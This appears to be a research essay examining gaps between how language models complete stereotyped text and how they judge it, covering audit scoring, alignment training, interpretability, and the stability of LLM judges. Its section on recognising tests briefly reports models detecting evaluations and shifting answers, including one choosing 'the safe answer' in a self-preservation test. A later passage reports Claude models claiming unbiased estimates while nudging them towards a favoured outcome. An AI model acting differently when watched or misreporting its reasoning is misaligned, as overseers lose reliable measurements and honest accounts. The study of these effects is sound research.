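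*Redirected, Not Removed* is an April 2026 audit by Kumar and colleagues for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety testing. Some of its scores run against the idea of two levels, although its conclusion appears at first to support it. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 on explicit decisions and 0.574 on sentence completion, and it is not the only model with scores in that direction. The audit has seven tasks, ordered from explicit to implicit, and four of the seven models averaged higher on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones. Across all seven models, the averages were 0.76 on the explicit tasks and 0.69 on the implicit ones.

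The audit's explanation is that alignment training works through refusals. Its score leaves these out:

SS = stereotyped choices / answered prompts

The score covers only the answers that remain after refusals, so it needs to be reported with the refusal rate. A model that refused 99 prompts out of 100 and gave one stereotyped answer would score 1.00, the same as a model that gave 100 stereotyped answers. The audit reports a result close to this for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 1.00 on decisions from only 136 scored answers, although the task has 2,478 prompts.

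The way missing answers are counted can change which task looks more biased. If only GPT-5.4-mini's refusals count as unbiased, decisions look more biased than completions, at 0.77 to 0.56. However, the audit lists only 1,227 scored decisions for this model, about half of the 2,478 prompts. If the model received every prompt and all the unscored ones count as unbiased, its decision score drops to 0.50, below its completion score. Refusals alone don't explain so many missing answers. Some replies may have been off-topic, or the model may not have received every prompt.

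Even with complete data, 1.00 and 0.574 would be hard to compare. In the decision task, the model picks one of two people, so random choices would score 0.5. In sentence completion, a judge checks free text for a stereotype, so a model that never wrote one would score 0. The two tasks have poor structural fit, in Payne and colleagues' sense of the term. GPT-5.4-mini was also the judge, so it graded its own completions, and it gave them a lower score than any other model's.

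The prompts set different tasks. One example from the fill-in-the-blank task asks for the "most contextually logical" group, and every model scored about 0.99 on that task. In the plausibility task, the model chooses which of two sentences makes more sense. An example from the audit's version of the Implicit Association Test tells the model to assign roles "based on common societal perceptions", which is close to asking for a stereotype.

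The wording doesn't predict the scores in any simple way, though. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.07 on the task that mentioned common perceptions. It scored 1.00 on the decision task, where the printed example is about who "should" be invited to eat with the village elders. This fits poorly with the different-questions explanation, under which we would expect fewer stereotypes when a prompt is about what should happen. Requiring a one-word choice may have mattered more than the word "should".

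Claude Haiku 4.5 may have scored low on plausibility (0.156) because of the order of the sentences. The first sentence always carried the stereotype, so a model that tended to choose the second would look unbiased. Huang found that Haiku 4.5 favoured the last option in yes-or-no questions, by 0.33 out of a maximum of 1. This preference may not extend to whole sentences, but swapping the two sentences would have shown whether it did.

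### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test would independently vary the direction of the sentence (stereotyped or reversed), the question asked about it, and its supposed author. The researcher would write a sentence in each direction for every pair of occupations. The model would judge each sentence in a new conversation, answering one of four questions: whether it is true, whether it describes a typical pattern in the workforce, whether it is fair to women and men, or whether it would be acceptable to say at work.

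Without a label, a model receives the same text whether it wrote "Women are nurses as men are surgeons" earlier or a person did, so any difference in how it treats the two would be due to chance. In that sense, the original test examined how models judge the kind of sentence they tend to write, rather than how they judge their own work. The new experiment would therefore attribute the sentence to the model in one condition, attribute it to somebody else in another, and use no label in a third.

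Two directions, four questions and three authorship conditions make 24 combinations. Asking each question in its opposite form as well ("Is this sentence untrue?") doubles that to 48. With 40 pairs of occupations, that comes to 1,920 prompts for one run of one model, far fewer than the 14,400 trials in the 2025 study.

The researcher would also add versions of the completion task that, unlike the open instruction, ask the model to fill the blanks so that the sentence is true, typical, fair or acceptable. The completion and the verdict would then answer the same question, as in Payne and colleagues' matched photo ratings. If a model fills in "women" and "men" to make the sentence typical, then answers that it is not typical, it has contradicted itself. The explanations predict different results for this test.

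| Explanation | Stereotyped sentence | Reversed sentence | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Accepted as typical, rejected as fair or acceptable | Rejected as typical | The gap mostly disappears when both tasks ask the same question |
| Rule against generalisations about gender | Rejected on all four questions | Rejected on all four questions | The model accepts comparisons that don't involve people |
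| Pull towards "no" | "No" to most questions | "No" to most questions | "No" again when the question takes its opposite form |
| Two levels of bias | Rejected, even as typical | Rejected less often | The gap remains when both tasks ask the same question |
| Reaction to authorship | Verdict depends on the label | Verdict depends on the label | The label also affects verdicts on neutral sentences |

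The prediction from the theory of two levels of bias is the least certain, because Zhao and colleagues never specified how a conscious attitude should affect the answer to a factual question. A person can oppose stereotypes and still know that most nurses are women. But if the gap disappears whenever the model answers the same question in both tasks, the theory has no inconsistency to explain.

Some of the occupations should also be jobs that people picture as male but that women mostly hold, or the reverse. A model that follows workforce statistics and one that repeats common associations would complete sentences about those jobs differently, but they would agree on nurses and surgeons. Adding pairs would help more than adding runs. Huang treats each dilemma as the unit of analysis, so even 1.35 million trials provide no more than 18 independent units for any comparison.

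The researcher should also let the model give some verdicts in its own words and have a second model classify them. Huang tried this with the moral dilemmas. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings on numerical scales. In a free answer, the model can give a verdict such as "true of the workforce, but unfair as a statement about women", which it would have to reduce to a single word if asked to choose "right or wrong".

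## What in a model's training produces the gap?

Even if a model is answering different questions when it completes a text and when it judges one, something in its training must make the answers differ so much. Comparing a base model with its aligned version is a natural way to test whether text prediction or alignment contributes more to the gap. Most of the evidence comes from Meta's Llama models, because Meta publishes both versions.

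### Text prediction and scale

Training a model to predict text could produce the gap by itself. People often write about male surgeons and female nurses, but many reject stereotypes when they answer questionnaires. A model that predicts both kinds of text well will fill in a blank with a stereotype and then reject the finished sentence, whether or not the model has anything resembling an attitude.

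In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested the base versions of eight Llama models, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. Larger models with more training data scored lower on the agreement scale and higher on the masked-word test. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 0.03 on the agreement scale and about 0.72 on the masked-word test, a large gap for a model without alignment training.

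Part of the trend may come from models learning to do the tasks. Two of the five options on the agreement scale count as stereotyped, so a model that picked at random would have a direct score of 0.40. Picking names at random would give an indirect score of about 0.28. A small base model that can barely follow the instructions might start near these values, and both scores would then change as it got better at the tasks.

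The largest model's scores are too far from these values for guessing to explain them. But base models sometimes continue a prompt instead of answering it. If unusable replies counted as non-stereotyped, the 0.03 may partly reflect how rarely the model gave a clear answer.

The effects of size and data are also hard to separate. Comparing the Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters isolates size fairly well, because both were trained on the same amount of text. Comparing Llama 2 70B with Llama 3 70B isolates the amount of data less cleanly, because the sources of the text may have changed too. Newer training data may even include replies by aligned chatbots, in which case a recent base model could learn some of their behavior from those replies.

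### Alignment training

To test alignment more directly, Zhao and colleagues took the base versions of LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B and trained them on a public dataset from Anthropic. Each item in it contains two chatbot replies, one of which people had marked as less harmful. The training method, direct preference optimization, minimises

loss = −log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

where w is the preferred reply, l is the rejected one, π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability that it gave before this training, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The setting β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point.

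The researchers repeated both bias tests every 100 training steps (3,200 comparisons) until one kind of bias had almost disappeared. The direct score fell in both models and reached nearly zero in the larger one. The indirect score stayed within a fairly narrow range.

This is good evidence that preference training can lower direct scores, because the rest of each model's history stayed the same. It also makes sense given the data, since a sentence that openly states a stereotype resembles the replies that people marked as harmful, while choosing "Emily" to fill a blank does not. But the team reported no results for harmless statements, so the models may have learned to disagree more often in general.

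The results for larger models are harder to interpret. Across the six stereotypes, the aligned version of the 405-billion-parameter model had average scores of 0.21 on the direct test and 0.68 on the indirect test. If the base model's averages cover the same six, the aligned version endorsed more stereotypes than the base model did. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different pattern in Llama 3 70B, using stereotypes that link Black people with negative words, guilt and weapons.

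| Model and study | Version | Direct score | Indirect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Zhao and colleagues | Base | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| | Aligned | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 70B, Sun and colleagues | Base | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| | Aligned | 0.08 | 0.91 |

The base version of the 70-billion-parameter model may not have done either task properly. Some of the direct prompts allow only "agree" or "disagree", so random answers would score about 0.50, as would random pairing on the indirect test. Aligned Llama models have also learned to follow instructions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that skill from the effect of learning which answers are acceptable.

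In their 2026 audit, Kumar and colleagues attribute the gap to alignment, but they did not test a base model. For comparison, they used two versions of Grok-4.1, which they describe as less aligned. Both versions scored somewhat higher on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones.

These findings are compatible if both stages of training contribute to the gap. Text prediction can teach a large model common associations and the disapproval people express when someone states a stereotype openly. Alignment can then make the model express that disapproval more reliably, mainly on prompts that resemble the training examples. A gap could therefore exist before alignment and grow because of it, especially in small models whose direct scores start high.

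The aligned 405-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this account very well. Its direct scores were highest for occupations and careers, so it may have been agreeing with what looked like facts about work. Alternatively, the base model may have scored too low, at 0.03, because it failed to answer.

### Reading "black" as a colour

Sun and colleagues propose a more specific reason for the high indirect scores on race. They argue that alignment makes a model less likely to treat "black" and "white" as races when the words could also be colours, so the model doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racial stereotypes.

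In their indirect test, the model receives two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and has to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. In the direct test, it states how far it agrees with a pairing of the same words. The team wrote 9,232 prompts and matched the two versions in length, word order and response format, so the two tests have much better structural fit than most such pairs. The match isn't perfect, because one version of the direct prompt mentions "white people" and "black people" where the indirect prompt has only the colour words.

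The aligned 70-billion-parameter model gave the stereotyped answer in 91.4% of the indirect trials. Telling it to consider the words purely as colours hardly changed this (93.6%). When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the figure fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random pairing.

The team then looked inside the 8-billion-parameter model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour. They then replaced the placeholder's activations with those that "black" or "white" had produced in an association prompt, and measured how the two probabilities changed:

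race-blind score = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race)

A positive score means the activations push the model towards "color". The aligned model scored 0.188 on ordinary indirect prompts, 0.189 when the prompt described the words as colours, and −0.345 when it used names. The base model scored −0.022 on ordinary indirect prompts, so its activations favoured neither meaning strongly.

If the model's scores are high because it misses the racial meaning of "black" and "white", restoring that meaning should lower them. Sun and colleagues copied activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the aligned 8-billion-parameter model, and its indirect score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The score fell most when they copied the activations into early layers. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms, which lowered the score to 42.4%.

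The first intervention had a smaller effect but is the cleaner test, because the fine-tuning examples also taught the model to talk about discrimination. In one example, White and Black employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias. Either intervention might also have lowered the score by making the words harder to process, since random pairing would give 50%. But copying activations into later layers had little effect, which counts against general disruption.

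The 8-billion-parameter model is also an awkward choice for explaining the gap, because its aligned version gave biased answers on 61.1% of the direct prompts before any intervention. Fine-tuning its early layers cut this to 11.5%, so recognising race appears to help on both tests. The larger model is a better example of the gap, since it gave biased answers on only 8% of the direct prompts, but the team didn't try the interventions on it.

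Sun and colleagues count pairing "black" with "grenade" as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, even if the model was treating "black" as a colour. This is a reasonable standard for harm, but it leaves open whether alignment strengthened a racial association or changed which meaning of the word the model used. A change in meaning doesn't explain the nurses-and-surgeons result, since "women" and "men" have no comparable second meaning.

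Making a model pay more attention to race can be the wrong remedy for other tasks. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen job applicants and found differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race or gender. They reduced the differences to less than 2.5% by neutralising the models' internal signals for race and gender, so these signals seem to have caused the unequal treatment in hiring.

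### Recognising a test of bias

A model might also reject a stereotyped sentence because it recognises a test and gives the approved answer. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour on a 100-item personality questionnaire. They started a new conversation for each batch of one to 20 questions, so larger batches gave the model more evidence that it was taking a personality test.

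As the batches grew from one question to 20, GPT-4's answers moved towards the socially desirable end of the scale by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Its neuroticism score, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02 out of 5. After seeing five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time.

Salecha and colleagues also told GPT-4 that it was completing a personality survey. Even when it had only one question to answer, this shifted its answers about as much as asking five questions at once. This is fairly strong evidence that recognising the survey changes the answers. The shift also depended on the wording, since it fell by about half when the researchers reworded every question in the negative. However, these models are several generations old, and a personality test doesn't measure prejudice.

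Newer models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters, the activations of larger models distinguished the two more clearly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

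A model may represent this information without using it to choose an answer, but some evidence suggests that models do use it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the exact purpose of an alignment test. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models resist replacement by a better system, some models appeared to recognise the purpose of the test and adjust their answers. One wrote of choosing "the safe answer". None of these studies measured agreement with stereotypes.

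If recognising a test merely hid a model's stereotypes, they should reappear when the prompt looks less like a test. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, models showed little bias on simple hiring prompts. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, its culture and a demand for applicants in the top 10%, the models consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The realistic prompts therefore didn't reveal a hidden preference for White men.

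The three closed models tested in *ImplicitBBQ* had nearly the same bias scores when the questions hinted at a person's group as when they named it, so the paper is also poor evidence for hidden stereotypes in those models. Models may recognise indirect tests too, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet frequently named the Implicit Association Test while reasoning through an adapted version of it. Recognition could produce a gap only if it happened more often on the direct test or affected the answers there more strongly.

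### Reasoning before answering

Apsel and Jones ran their word-association test 50 times for each model and stereotype, with and without reasoning. On a scale from −1 to 1, reasoning reduced the average score from 0.488 to 0.299. The effect varied greatly between model families.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 | 0.408 |
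| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 | 0.283 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 | 0.001 |

The reduction for GPT may be larger than the table shows. Averaging its scores for the 15 separate stereotypes gives 0.590 without reasoning (GPT-4.1) and 0.192 with it (o3), a fall of 0.398. Some of this fall may come from other differences between the two models. The comparison is cleaner for Claude because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

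We can learn almost nothing about reasoning from the Llama result. Llama 3.3 has no reasoning mode, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to its prompt. But in the same prompt, they told it not to include any additional text in its response. If Llama followed that instruction, it couldn't write out the steps, and we would expect its scores to barely change. Gemini is a better counterexample because it had a real reasoning mode and its scores still changed very little.

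Across the four families, scores fell significantly for 10 of the 15 stereotypes. The score linking "Black" with guilt fell from 0.990 to 0.560, and the score linking men with careers and women with family fell from 0.826 to 0.352. The skin-tone score barely changed, from 0.993 to 0.991, perhaps because "dark" and "light" are ambiguous.

Reasoning didn't always bring scores closer to zero. The score linking old people with unpleasant words rose from 0.467 for GPT-4.1 to 0.752 for o3. Claude's score for body weight went from −0.131 to −0.719, a much stronger counter-stereotypical association. Apsel and Jones also cite earlier studies in which reasoning increased bias on direct tests, so reasoning doesn't reliably make models fairer.

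### Do the psychological theories predict these results?

The suppression account holds that people hide prejudices others would disapprove of, so it predicts that direct and indirect measures will agree when there is little to hide. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Value Leakage* that fits this prediction. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and then, in a separate conversation, asked them to pick randomly between two activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred.

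The account fits the 405-billion-parameter base model less well, because that model rejected stereotyped sentences before any alignment training had rewarded it for doing so. The model may have been imitating people who suppress their prejudices, but text prediction can explain such imitation without assuming that the model has a prejudice to suppress.

Dual-process theories predict that deliberation will change automatic responses. But in the 2023 test, GPT-4 gave its verdict before its reasons, so it evidently needed no more written deliberation to reject the sentence about secretaries and CEOs than to complete it.

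The reasoning experiments are a fairer test of these theories. Apsel and Jones predicted a general reduction in indirect associations, but found no significant reduction for non-social words such as "cause". The MODE model is compatible with this result because it requires both a motive and an opportunity to correct a response, and a language model has no obvious motive to correct its associations with "cause".

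Gemini's results are harder to explain this way. In the 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini-2.0-Flash rejected almost every stereotyped sentence about race, which might count as evidence of a motive. Reasoning gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the opportunity, yet it still scored 0.998 when pairing "Black" with unpleasant words. The two versions may differ, or the newer model may have read the word as a colour. Calling its motive too weak only restates the result unless researchers measure the motive separately.

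A simpler explanation is that models apply what they learned in alignment training when something in the context resembles the training examples. Reasoning would then lower a score mainly when the model writes that the task involves a stereotype. Researchers could check this by comparing runs where the reasoning mentions stereotypes with runs where it doesn't. They should treat the reasoning with some caution, because Betley and colleagues found that Claude models often claimed to be giving unbiased estimates while adjusting them towards an outcome they favoured.

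## Does an LLM judge repeat its verdict when nothing has changed?

Comparing what a model writes with what it accepts requires its verdicts to be fairly stable. If GPT-4 had called the secretaries-and-CEOs sentence wrong on one run and right on the next, it would have had no settled judgment for its completion to contradict.

Recent judges repeat most of their verdicts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges from the Gemini and Claude families compare pairs of answers ten times each at a temperature of 0. Two runs gave different verdicts on between 0.13% and about 10% of the comparisons, depending on the judge. The disagreements tend to cluster in close cases, which limits how much an evaluator gains by repeating the test.

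### Why the same input can produce two verdicts

Random sampling makes some disagreement between runs normal at any temperature above 0. Sampling matters more when the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, because the verdict tends to follow from the explanation. The judge might begin one run by noting that the nursing sentence generalises about women, and another by noting that it sounds complimentary.

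A temperature of 0 removes the random draws but not the effects of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model does an enormous number of such additions to score each token.

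Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes variation in hosted models mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests processed together. Providers batch requests from many users, so batch size depends on how busy the server is. It can change the order in which the model's calculations add numbers, and therefore the last digits of a token's score. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, the model may pick a different one, and everything it writes afterwards can change. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, also names batch size as the largest source of variation.

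Software can avoid the problem by doing the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Thinking Machines published code that does this and used it to run Qwen3-8B, a small open model, deterministically. Evaluators can use such code if they run the judge themselves, but not if they rely on a commercial service that doesn't offer it. Ayyagari suspects that rounding and batching caused the disagreements between the four judges' runs, but didn't test this.

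Providers can also replace or adjust a model without telling its users, so Norman and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026. In Ayyagari's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 each ranked ten models and put about 5 of the 45 possible pairs in opposite orders. These were openly different versions, so a silent update might have a smaller effect. One way to detect an update is to re-judge a fixed set of texts from time to time. If verdicts a month apart disagree more often than verdicts an hour apart, the provider has probably changed something.

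A small change in a score can change the label if the score crosses a cut-off. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), a study of text written by base models, reports that the same passage scored 5.24 one night and 4.48 the next, which would change its label if the cut-off were 5 but not if it were 3. When Claude Opus 5 judged each passage five times, its scores for a passage typically spanned 0.71 points. Claude Sonnet 5 often showed no spread, but only because it repeatedly scored the same passages zero.

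### Three measures of stability

Researchers measure stability in several ways, and one judge can look very different depending on the choice. The repeat flip rate is the share of repeated runs on one item that depart from that item's majority verdict. The order flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when the two compared answers swap places. Norman and colleagues calculate test-retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha:

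α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is how often two runs on the same item disagree, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the items at random. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose a judge has to say which of two replies, X or Y, is more stereotyped. It judges each of four pairs five times with X first and five times with Y first.

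| Pair | Verdicts with X first | Verdicts with Y first | Repeat flip rate with X first | Does the order change the majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X five times | X five times | 0% | No |
| 2 | X four times, Y once | X five times | 20% | No |
| 3 | X five times | Y five times | 0% | Yes |
| 4 | Y five times | Y five times | 0% | No |

The average repeat flip rate is 5%. The order flip rate is 25% because the judge always picks whichever reply comes first in pair 3.

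To find alpha for the runs with X first, we compare every run with every other run on the same pair. The runs disagree in 4 of 10 comparisons on pair 2 and never on the other pairs, so Dₒ is 0.10. Of the 20 verdicts, 14 are for X and 6 are for Y, so Dₑ is 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.44. Alpha is therefore about 0.77.

If we replace pair 4 with another pair on which the judge always picks X, alpha drops to 0, although the judge is as steady as before. Nineteen of its 20 verdicts are now X, and shuffling them among the pairs would produce just as much agreement. A low alpha can therefore mean that the judge is erratic or that nearly all the items have the same answer. An evaluator who tests a bias judge on texts that are almost all harmless could easily get a low alpha for the second reason.

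"Flip rate" has more than one meaning. Ayyagari uses it for the share of pairs of runs that disagree. For pair 2, that share is 40%, twice the repeat flip rate. Figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

### A judge that repeats itself but depends on the order

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine companies and collected about 541,000 judgments. For 17 of the judges, they repeated each comparison three to five times at a temperature of 0, with the answers in both orders. One test set, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of answers on subjects such as mathematics and coding, each labeled to show which answer is objectively correct. Some of the JudgeBench results are below. The repeat flip rates are 1 minus the published self-consistency scores.

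| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Repeat flip rate | Order flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 1.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 6.1% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.868 | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Average of 17 judges | 0.913 | 5.0% | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were about equally good at repeating their verdicts. But swapping the order of the answers changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts and only about 2% of the other two models' verdicts. Repeat noise could account for at most about 3 percentage points of Qwen's figure. Qwen also picked the correct answer only 64.5% of the time, excluding ties. On many questions it may have been unable to tell which answer was right and chosen by position instead, which a model can do very consistently when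 the order stays the same.

For less stable judges, some of the order flips may be noise. Noise at GPT-5.4-mini's repeat flip rate of 6.7% could account for up to about 13 percentage points of its order flip rate if the researchers compared one run in each order. Comparing majority verdicts would remove much of this noise.

Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum where they could, and used a single prompt template, so the same models might do better or worse in normal use. Order effects are also much weaker in newer models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how many verdicts changed when the answers were reordered, beyond the number expected by chance. The excess was 37 per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but 1 to 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5.

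When a judge labels one text at a time, the order of the labels can affect its verdict, as Huang found with "yes" and "no". Evaluators should vary that order, just as they would swap the two answers in a pairwise comparison.

### Fifty runs of the same comparison

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used far fewer questions but repeated each one many more times. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. The average repeat flip rate was 13.6%.

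The rates behind this average varied widely between questions. The median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan split the questions into 14 stable ones, with an average rate of 2.9%, and 15 unstable ones, with an average of 23.6%. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's rate reached 56%, meaning that its most common verdict came up in 44% of the runs. The rate could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie.

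Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced inconsistency more for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini's average rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 13.9% to 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini still had a rate of 50% on one question.

The 13.6% figure is probably higher than most evaluators would see. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which the judges rated 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, which may have caused some of the changes in verdict, especially as Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the first answer. Both models came from one company and are now old.

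Yagubyan also estimated how often a majority vote of a few runs would match the majority of all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. On average, it took about 3 runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the unstable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%. When a judge is split almost evenly, the 50-run majority is partly luck, so a smaller vote is less likely to match it.

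### Two hundred responses judged twice

The test most relevant to bias comes from Kumar and colleagues, whose 2026 audit used GPT-5.4-mini to judge three of its seven tasks. They had the model judge a random sample of 200 responses twice at a temperature of 0. It assigned the same response type, such as a refusal or a direct answer, in 193 cases (96.5%) and the same stereotype label in 188 (94.0%).

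Most of the 12 changed labels were on long-form answers with scores near the cut-off. GPT-5.4-mini scores these answers from 1 to 4 on several aspects, such as framing and tone, and an average of 3 or more counts as stereotyped. A small change in the average, such as from 2.9 to 3.1, therefore changes the label.

With only 200 responses, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%. Another judge might be more consistent, since GPT-5.4-mini had the second-lowest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges on JudgeBench.

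This disagreement is far too small to explain re-judge inconsistency. In the 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, even the smallest average gap between completions and verdicts was more than 50 points. Random flips don't explain the exceptions very well either, because they would probably have been spread over several occupation pairs, and GPT-4's ten endorsements in 2023 were all about sewing and carpentry.

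The 6% is harder to interpret as a measure of the judge, because very different patterns can produce it. If a text has a probability p of getting its less common label on any run, two runs will disagree with probability

d = 2p(1 − p)

If the probability p that the judge gives its less common verdict is the same for every text, a disagreement rate of 6% means that p is about 3.1%. Each text then has a clear label, which the judge occasionally fails to give. But the judge could also produce the same 6% by always repeating its verdict on 88% of the texts and choosing between two verdicts at random on the other 12%, since two random choices disagree half the time.

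Majority voting has very different effects in the two cases. If an evaluator took a majority vote for each text and then repeated the whole procedure, the two votes would disagree on the following shares of texts.

| Runs in each vote | Every text has a 3.1% chance of a flip | 12% of texts are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 6.0% |

Taking the majority verdict from five runs nearly eliminates occasional slips, but it doesn't help with texts whose verdicts are effectively random. Judging each text twice can't distinguish these two patterns, but judging it ten times could. With occasional slips, about 27% of the texts would change label at least once, usually on a single run. If the verdicts on some texts were random, only about 12% of the texts would change label, and their labels would be split fairly evenly.

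Ayyagari's ten runs suggest that real judges are closer to the coin-toss pattern. On one benchmark with 5,000 comparisons, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of all comparisons, but on about 40% of those where its verdict ever changed across the ten runs. Its verdict therefore changed on roughly 12% of the comparisons. If every comparison had had the same small chance of a slip, the verdict would have changed on about 22% of them, and two runs would have disagreed on only about 22% of those. These comparisons were about the general quality of answers, not bias, but the verdict changes near Kumar and colleagues' cut-off also suggest the coin-toss pattern.

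Collecting more votes helps little when the judge's verdicts on a text are evenly split. The evaluator could report the text's average score or label it "borderline" instead. Moving the cut-off would mostly change which texts are borderline. Running the judge ten times on a small sample would show how common these texts are before anyone pays for repeated runs on the full set.

Borderline texts may hardly affect an audit's overall result. Kumar and colleagues don't report the directions in which the 12 labels changed, but if six had changed from stereotyped to unbiased and six the other way, the stereotype score would have stayed the same. Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's top one, top three and top five models were the same on all ten runs, even though its verdicts on some individual comparisons changed. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, two of the less stable judges, changed their top three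 or top five in roughly half of the pairs of runs. Repeat-run disagreement therefore matters most when an evaluator acts on single verdicts, for example by deleting every text that a judge flags, or when two models have nearly the same score.

### Occasion noise and its limits

A person can also judge the same case differently at different times, perhaps because of mood or tiredness. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this "occasion noise". As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes, they distinguish it from bias, level noise and pattern noise. Level noise occurs when some judges are stricter than others overall, and pattern noise when judges respond differently to particular cases, even if they are equally strict on average.

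Repeat-run disagreement is an LLM judge's version of occasion noise, caused by random draws and server load instead of mood. It is easier to measure in a model than in a person, because someone who judges the same case twice may remember the first answer, while a model in a new conversation doesn't have its earlier verdict in the context. Averaging repeated runs of one judge reduces occasion noise but not level or pattern noise.

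Repeated runs also can't show whether a verdict depends on the wording of the instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates the effect of wording from the judges' own noise by collecting four verdicts on each item, two with each of two wordings. Rewording changed verdicts more than noise did, especially when judges gave ratings instead of making choices. In Yagubyan's study, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Even a judge with perfect test-retest reliability may therefore be giving verdicts that depend on the prompt's wording.

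Some reliability statistics don't require any repeated runs, which makes them cheap but easy to misread. Zhu examines one called KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²)

In the KR-20 formula, K is the number of items on the checklist, pⱼ is the share of answers marked as containing item j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. The formula doesn't take into account whether the judge's marks are correct. If all the answers have similar totals, s² is small and KR-20 will be low however accurate the judge is.

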